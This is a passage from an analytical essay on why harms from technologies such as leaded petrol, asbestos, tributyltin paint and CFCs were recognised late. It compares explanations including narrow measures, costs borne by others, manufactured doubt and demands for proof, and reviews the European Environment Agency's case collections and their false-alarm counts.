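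This history partly supports the damage claim, because controlling dust cost money and most of the harm from uncontrolled dust fell on sick workers and their families. The visibility claim is wrong if it means that nobody noticed the harm. It is closer to the truth if it means that companies did not count the harm, since most of the cost stayed out of their accounts until people sued. The lateness claim explains some of the delay in acting on asbestosis, but much less of the delay in discovering the cancers, which would have taken decades to appear even if the factories had never tried to make a profit.

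### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley, who had introduced lead into petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators around 1930. They were safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced because they do not burn and are much less poisonous. Companies later used them in spray cans and foam.

The property that made them safe in a kitchen made them dangerous high in the atmosphere. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

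Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this warning in 1974 on the basis of chemistry alone, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts that scientists were ready to take the idea seriously because Paul Crutzen and others had already warned that nitrogen from human activities could destroy ozone. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

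This is strong evidence against the visibility claim, because scientists recognised the danger, and a government acted on it, before the harm had lowered anyone's measure. Thinner ozone would not have made a refrigerator cool less well or a spray can work less reliably, so the makers' own measures would probably never have revealed the problem. Some American shoppers stopped buying aerosols after 1974, but they were responding to the warning rather than to any effect of ozone loss.

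The international response was slower. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Their measurements came from a British research station there that had recorded ozone since the 1950s and had no stake in selling CFCs. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, and in March 1989 ministers in Brussels accepted that production had to end.

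The treaty came only after scientists had seen actual damage, and the Antarctic losses were much larger than anyone had predicted, so the theory of 1974 had not revealed the full danger. A defender of the visibility claim could fairly cite this as evidence that measurement matters, but the measurement was independent of any proxy, and the ban of 1978 came before scientists had seen the damage.

Accounts of the case differ over how quickly the world reacted. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) describes "an immediate global response" to Molina and Rowland, although 13 years passed before the treaty. Mégie (2006) stresses the gap between the first concerns in the early 1970s and international rules in the mid-1980s. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Thirteen years was a slow response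 to a chemical that stays in the air for decades, but the responses to lead and asbestos took longer.

CFCs support the claim that optimizing for what is measured can damage what is not, because makers and buyers chose them for their stability and safety in use without measuring their effect on the ozone layer. They give little support to the claim that such optimizing delays the discovery of harm. The pursuit of sales did not stop outside scientists from discovering the danger, though it may have made some companies slower to accept it.

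### The four dates compared

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a warning. Blaber described the snails in 1970 but did not know that paint was responsible, and scientists identified TBT only around 1980, after the oysters had begun to fail. Sales of leaded petrol fell in 1924 because of deaths in factories, and the damage to converters was not a harm to health, so both entries would be blank if we counted only harm from exhaust. But the promoters' own measure did not fall before the first warning in any of the four cases.

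| Technology | First credible warning | First damage to the promoters' own measure | First damage to another party's measure | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922, before sales began | 1924, local sales bans after workers died | By 1971, lead shown to ruin catalytic converters | 1924, local bans; 1973, national rules on unleaded petrol and lead content |
| Tributyltin paint | 1970, deformed snails; about 1980, paint identified as the cause | None before regulation | 1974–76, oysters in Arcachon Bay | 1982 in France; 1987 in Britain; 2008 for large ships |
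| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors | 1982, bankruptcy of Johns Manville | By 1918, insurers expected losses | 1931, British dust rules; 1999, British ban |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1974, from theory | None from ozone loss | None before the first ban | 1978, US ban on most aerosol uses; 1987, Montreal Protocol |

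## Why harms are recognised late: the explanations compared

In all four histories, someone gave a credible warning before the promoters' own measure fell, so that fall cannot have been the first sign of danger. A narrow measure could still cause delay by leaving people with no reason to look for a harm or act on a warning. *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay by the Consilience Project, makes roughly this argument.

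### The argument from narrow progress

The Consilience Project argues that governments and companies judge progress by a few figures, mostly economic and military, and that whatever those figures leave out "is often harmed in its pursuit". The benefits of a new product appear quickly and close to the people who make and buy it, while the harms tend to appear later, farther away and mixed with the effects of other causes. People therefore call the product progress and build on it before anyone can connect it to the harm.

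The essay adds several reasons why this doesn't correct itself. Competition tends to favour companies that ignore their side effects. Researchers whose methods predict well become more confident in them and less curious about what those methods leave out. Regulators set a limit for each chemical separately, but no test can show what hundreds of chemicals do together when each is within its limit. And once a pollutant has reached everybody, no unexposed group is left for comparison.

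The main example is artificial fertiliser. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber turned nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work on an industrial scale. The Consilience Project accepts that this largely freed humanity from famine, and that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it. It then lists more than 30 side effects. Some follow directly from the chemistry. Nitrogen washes off the fields into rivers and coastal waters and feeds algae, which leave too little oxygen in the water for fish to live. Nitrate gets into drinking water, and ammonia from the fields helps to form fine particles in the air. Others are much more remote, such as the growth of cities and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle, and the Project concedes that the causal links vary.

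The fertiliser example illustrates well how unmeasured things get damaged, because a farmer who judges fertiliser by yield has no reason to count dead fish. It gives much weaker support to the claim that such damage is recognised late. The essay gives no dates for when people noticed these harms, so a reader cannot tell whether they noticed late, or whether they would have noticed sooner if farmers had measured something besides yield. A dead zone at sea also doesn't reduce a wheat harvest, so fishers and water companies would have to discover most of these harms.

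Damage to the soil is a better candidate. According to the essay, industrial farming degrades the soil, and farmers then need synthetic fertiliser to keep it productive. Suppose a crop needs 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and the soil supplies 60 at first but one kilogram less each year. A farmer who makes up the difference with fertiliser will use 90 kilograms in the first year and 120 after 30 years. The harvest stays the same although the soil's contribution has halved, much as new loans kept the borrower's bank balance at zero. The fertiliser bill, up by a third, would reveal the problem. To show that the harm is recognised late, someone would need real records in which yields held steady while doses rose and the soil got poorer, and nobody worried until yields fell.

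The essay is weakest on the histories it mentions in passing. It groups asbestos with thalidomide as a harm that appeared quickly, although mesothelioma takes about 40 years to develop. It also concedes that some manufacturers hid or destroyed evidence, and that in many cases they knew about the harm long before the public did, so a narrow measure cannot have kept them ignorant of it.

### Slow harms and entrenched technologies

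Some harms would take a long time to discover even if everybody wanted to find them. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have a heart attack each year and that a new chemical raises this to 1.1 per cent. Researchers would need to follow about 160,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If 50 million people were exposed, the chemical would meanwhile cause 50,000 extra heart attacks a year. A rare disease with one main cause, such as mesothelioma, is far easier to trace to its cause once it has had time to develop.

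Mistaken beliefs can hide a harm as well. At Minamata in Japan, the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into the bay, poisoning people who ate its fish. According to the European Environment Agency, experts at first overlooked the damage to unborn children because doctors believed the poison could not cross the placenta.

David Collingridge thought that detecting harm was only part of the difficulty, because of a dilemma he described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

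Suppose that a product does £30 million of harm a year. Replacing it would cost £20 million after one year on the market and another £20 million for every year after that, as factories and customers adapt to it. If convincing evidence arrives after 15 years, replacement will cost £300 million, or ten years' worth of harm. A government that counts only the next five years of harm would have replaced the product after one year, but will now leave it on sale. The Consilience Project similarly says that people put up with the harm from pesticides because many farms could not survive without them. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised societies to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply after a mistake.

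### Costs that fall on other people

Economists have long had a simpler explanation for why harm continues. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou pointed out that sparks from railway engines damaged the woods beside the line. The railway did not pay for the trees, so it had too little reason to prevent the sparks. Pigou's remedy was a tax on such damage. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the railway and its neighbours could sometimes reach a bargain without a tax, provided that their legal rights were clear and bargaining cost little. They would also have to know that the sparks were causing the damage.

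Externalities explain why companies continue harmful practices better than they explain why nobody notices the harm, since an owner whose woodland burns notices at once. But they can delay discovery when the loss is spread across many people. If a chemical costs each of 10 million people £2 a year, a £100,000 study could reveal a loss of £20 million a year, but no single victim has a reason to pay for the study.

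### Manufactured doubt and the demand for proof

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame deliberate obstruction. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) they describe how American tobacco companies, faced with strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused cancer, paid for research and publicity to keep the question open. "Doubt is our product", a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. A few prominent physicists later disputed the science on other hazards such as global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had directed a research programme for a tobacco company. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted mainly from hostility to government regulation.

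Beryllium, a light metal used in nuclear weapons, is a similar case. The European Environment Agency describes decades of growing evidence that workers were getting an incurable lung disease at legal exposure levels. The American beryllium industry hired public relations firms and "product defence" consultants to dispute this evidence. When the industry could no longer credibly deny the harm, it found a new argument for postponing a stricter limit.

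Doubt delays action only if decision-makers are waiting for certainty. Philippe Grandjean, who studies environmental health, argues in a chapter for the European Environment Agency that governments have too often put off prevention because convincing evidence was supposedly lacking. He adds that when a study fails to establish a hazard, people often misread it as proof that there is none.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that a town would normally have 4 cases of a certain cancer in ten years, and that a factory doubles the risk, so that the expected number is 8. By the usual convention, researchers call a result significant only if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20, which here requires at least 9 cases. The town has only a 41 per cent chance of reaching 9, so a study will usually find no significant increase. Regulators who acted at 7 cases would detect the harmful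 factory 69 per cent of the time, but they would also wrongly blame a harmless one 11 per cent of the time. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations imply that an investigator should find different evidence. A company that never pays for a harm has little reason to study it, so its files should contain little about it. The files should contain a good deal more if the company spreads doubt about the harm, because it must know what it is disputing. If the harm is hard to detect, the company should know no more than anyone else, and publicly owned industries should be as slow as private ones to discover it.

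| Explanation | Who should notice first | What the promoters' records should show | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | Outsiders, because insiders watch the target | Detailed figures on the target and almost none on the harm | A fall in the target, or a broader measure |
| Harm hard to detect | People with the heaviest exposure or the longest records | No more than the public knows | A new instrument or a large study |
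| Collingridge's dilemma | Users or scientists, after the technology has spread | Real uncertainty at first, then worry about the cost of change | A cheap substitute |
| Costs fall on others | The victims | Little interest in the harm | A lawsuit, a tax or a refusal of insurance |
| Manufactured doubt | The company's own staff or advisers | Private knowledge and public denial | A leak, a court order or independent research |
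| Too much proof demanded | Outside scientists | The same studies that regulators have | A decisive study or a lower legal standard |

If narrow measures delay the recognition of harm, then among organisations that use the same technology, those with a broader measure should also notice the harm sooner. Nordic and American cattle breeders come closest to such a comparison, but the case supports only part of the prediction. The Nordic breeders acted on fertility decades before the Americans, although American geneticists had also noticed the decline.

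No single explanation in the table fits all the histories. Tributyltin fits the explanation that others bear the costs, because the oyster farmers noticed their losses first. Outside chemists gave the warning about chlorofluorocarbons, and the United States acted first on spray cans, which were easy to make without them, as Collingridge would expect. Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's dilemma badly at first, since physicians foresaw the danger before the first sale, but the industry's control of the research fits manufactured doubt. Several explanations fit Minamata. Chisso knew that it was discharging methylmercury and hindered research into the disease, which doctors officially identified in 1956. The Japanese government conceded the cause only in 1968, after the company had stopped using the process that produced the methylmercury and the admission no longer threatened production.

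### Where the explanations combine

These causes of delay also reinforce one another. When a harm is slow to appear, there is real uncertainty about it, which a company can exaggerate, and a high standard of proof makes the exaggeration effective. As a technology becomes entrenched, its makers have more to lose and so more reason to spend money on creating doubt.

A narrow measure can result from the other causes. A manager who suspects that a broader measure would expose a liability has a reason to keep the narrow one. The narrow measure still hides the harm, but the manager is using it to keep the cost off the accounts, and replacing it would achieve little while that motive remained. One test is to offer the missing information free. Managers who had merely overlooked the harm should welcome it, while those who gain from ignorance should refuse or bury it. It is hard to argue that BP merely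 overlooked the problem, because the British regulator had told it two years before the Texas City explosion that it needed separate indicators for major hazards.

In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) use categories from a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton to separate three faults that lead an optimiser to harm other people. They illustrate *ignorance* with a company that gives its staff fixed times at the water cooler to cut queues, unaware that people exchange ideas there, and *error* with a company that trains a hiring program on its past decisions, falsely believing they were fair. The third fault is *immediacy of interests*, as when a company raises this quarter's sales with discounts and so teaches its customers to wait for the next promotion.

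Each fault has its own remedy. The first company can add the value of conversation to the formula that sets its timetable. The second can require every group's hiring rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If it hires 30 per cent of male applicants, for example, it must hire at least 24 per cent of female applicants. The third can add later effects on customers and the market to what it maximises. The examples are invented, apart from a reference to a real recruitment system at Amazon that was biased against women. Nokhiz and colleagues accept that one case may fit several categories.

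The distinction is useful for explaining why harms are recognised late, because better measurement corrects only some of these faults. It can remove ignorance and expose error, but it does not help when a company already knows about the later harm and prefers this quarter's profit. Ignorance and error therefore delay noticing a harm, while short-term interest delays acknowledging it and acting on it. In Canada's cod fishery, the fault was error until 1989 and short-term interest afterwards. The scheme has no category for concealment, so it cannot replace Oreskes and Conway's explanation.

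### What the large collections of cases found

The two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* are the best-known attempt to learn from many cases at once. The European Environment Agency commissioned 14 histories for the 2001 volume, including ones on fish stocks, medical radiation and mad cow disease. The 2013 volume added older harms such as tobacco smoke and vinyl chloride, as well as disputed or emerging ones such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. The editors and their advisers chose the topics. Specialists wrote the 2013 chapters around seven set questions, and other experts reviewed them.

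The editors concluded that in the nine histories of health hazards in the 2013 volume there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". They gave several reasons for delay across the cases:

- The problems were new and difficult.
- Officials evaluated the evidence poorly or inconsistently.
- Companies and leading scientists opposed action.
- Institutions favoured the status quo and the short term.

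Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode reviewed the behaviour of businesses for the same volume and found that in virtually every case the companies had thought it profitable to continue. They also warn against explaining everything by greed, because people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour without realising it.

The editors' list does not include a narrow target as a separate cause. The closest entries are market prices that leave out the cost of harm and "blind spots" in scientific knowledge. Overall, the collections favour explanations based on costs borne by others, corporate obstruction and excessive demands for proof.

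They also contain a case with no sign of concealment. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water suppliers in New England laid more than 700 miles of pipe with a plastic lining made using the solvent perchlorethylene. In 1976 investigators discovered that the solvent was leaching into the drinking water. Doctors had once used it to treat hookworm, so the medical literature already described side effects, but people in another profession made the decision to use the lining. David Ozonoff, who wrote the chapter, says that "the science has not been hidden" but that it failed to guide anyone's actions.

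Some figures in the 2013 volume support a broader version of the visibility claim. Over the previous decade, only about 1 per cent of the European Union's public research money for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying their possible hazards. Ten well-known substances, including lead and mercury, accounted for about half of all articles on chemicals in the main environmental journals. Independent measures can therefore be scarce even when no company with a sales target is at fault, because public funders and scientists tend to study what others have already studied.

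The editors did not score every case against every explanation, so the volumes cannot show how often each cause contributed to the delay or how many years it added.

### How many alarms were false

Critics of precaution reply that warnings are often wrong. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Much of this literature comes from opponents of regulation. For instance, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* includes the pesticide DDT.

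Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met this test. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the real issue was a choice between two risks.

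| Genuine false alarm | What the authorities did | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight | Had extra maize planted in 1971 | The disease did not devastate the crop again |
| Swine flu | Began vaccinating the whole US population in 1976 | The epidemic never came |
| Saccharin | Required a cancer warning from 1977 | The way it causes cancer in rats seems not to apply to people |
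| Food irradiation | Held back approval for about 20 years | Reviews found irradiated food safe to eat |

False alarms can do damage. The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme began after 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Even so, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

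The paper's count of 4 false alarms among 88 cases shows that many complaints about over-regulation are mistaken, but not how often precautionary decisions are mistaken, because the cases came from a list of complaints rather than a list of decisions. Its definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low. It excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. It also requires strong evidence of safety before an alarm counts as false, the reverse of requiring strong evidence of harm before acting. If every undecided case proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5 per cent to more than a third.

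### A study that would avoid the selection problem

Collections of late lessons cover harms already known to be serious, and the editors chose most of these cases because early warnings had gone unheeded. The early warnings in such a collection are nearly always right, but only because it leaves out the mistaken ones. It also leaves out harms that someone noticed and stopped quickly.

Collections of past cases leave out harms that nobody has recognised yet, which makes the usual delay look shorter than it is. Suppose that three products went on sale in 1980, and that people take 10, 30 and 50 years to recognise their harms. The average delay is 30 years. An editor compiling a book of such cases in 2013 would know about only the first two, and would calculate an average of 20 years.

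Allan Mazur avoided part of this problem by starting from warnings. He followed up 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about technologies as different as fluoridated water and birth control pills, and used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to separate the true warnings from the false ones. He wanted to find signs that people could have used at the time to decide which warnings to take seriously, such as who first raised the alarm and how the media covered it. This is a much fairer test of early warnings, but it still omits the harms that nobody warned about, which matter most to the visibility claim.

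To test the lateness claim, a study would have to start earlier, when the technologies were new. Researchers could draw 650 chemicals at random from those that went on sale between 1950 and 1970. One team would read only documents from each chemical's first few years. It would record what the makers were trying to maximise, who would bear the cost of any harm, how easily customers could switch to something else, and whether anyone independent was measuring likely side effects. A second team, without seeing the first team's records, would look for harms and record when somebody first noticed each one, when those responsible acknowledged it and when anybody acted. Chemicals with no known harm would stay in the study, because some may have harms that nobody has found yet.

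If one product in ten did serious harm, the researchers would have about 65 delays to compare. If half of those products had an independent measure, then under simple assumptions the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the usual delay. They could not detect a small effect, and comparing all six explanations would take a much larger sample.

Researchers would also have to ask why some harms had an independent measure. A government may start measuring because it already suspects a problem, and early discovery would owe as much to the suspicion as to the measurement. The most informative measurements would be those made for an unrelated reason, like the Antarctic ozone record, which began long before anyone suspected chlorofluorocarbons. Company files raise a similar problem, because historians have usually seen them after a court forced a company to hand them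 over, and people sue when they already suspect wrongdoing. To find out how common concealment is, researchers would need the files of companies that nobody sued.
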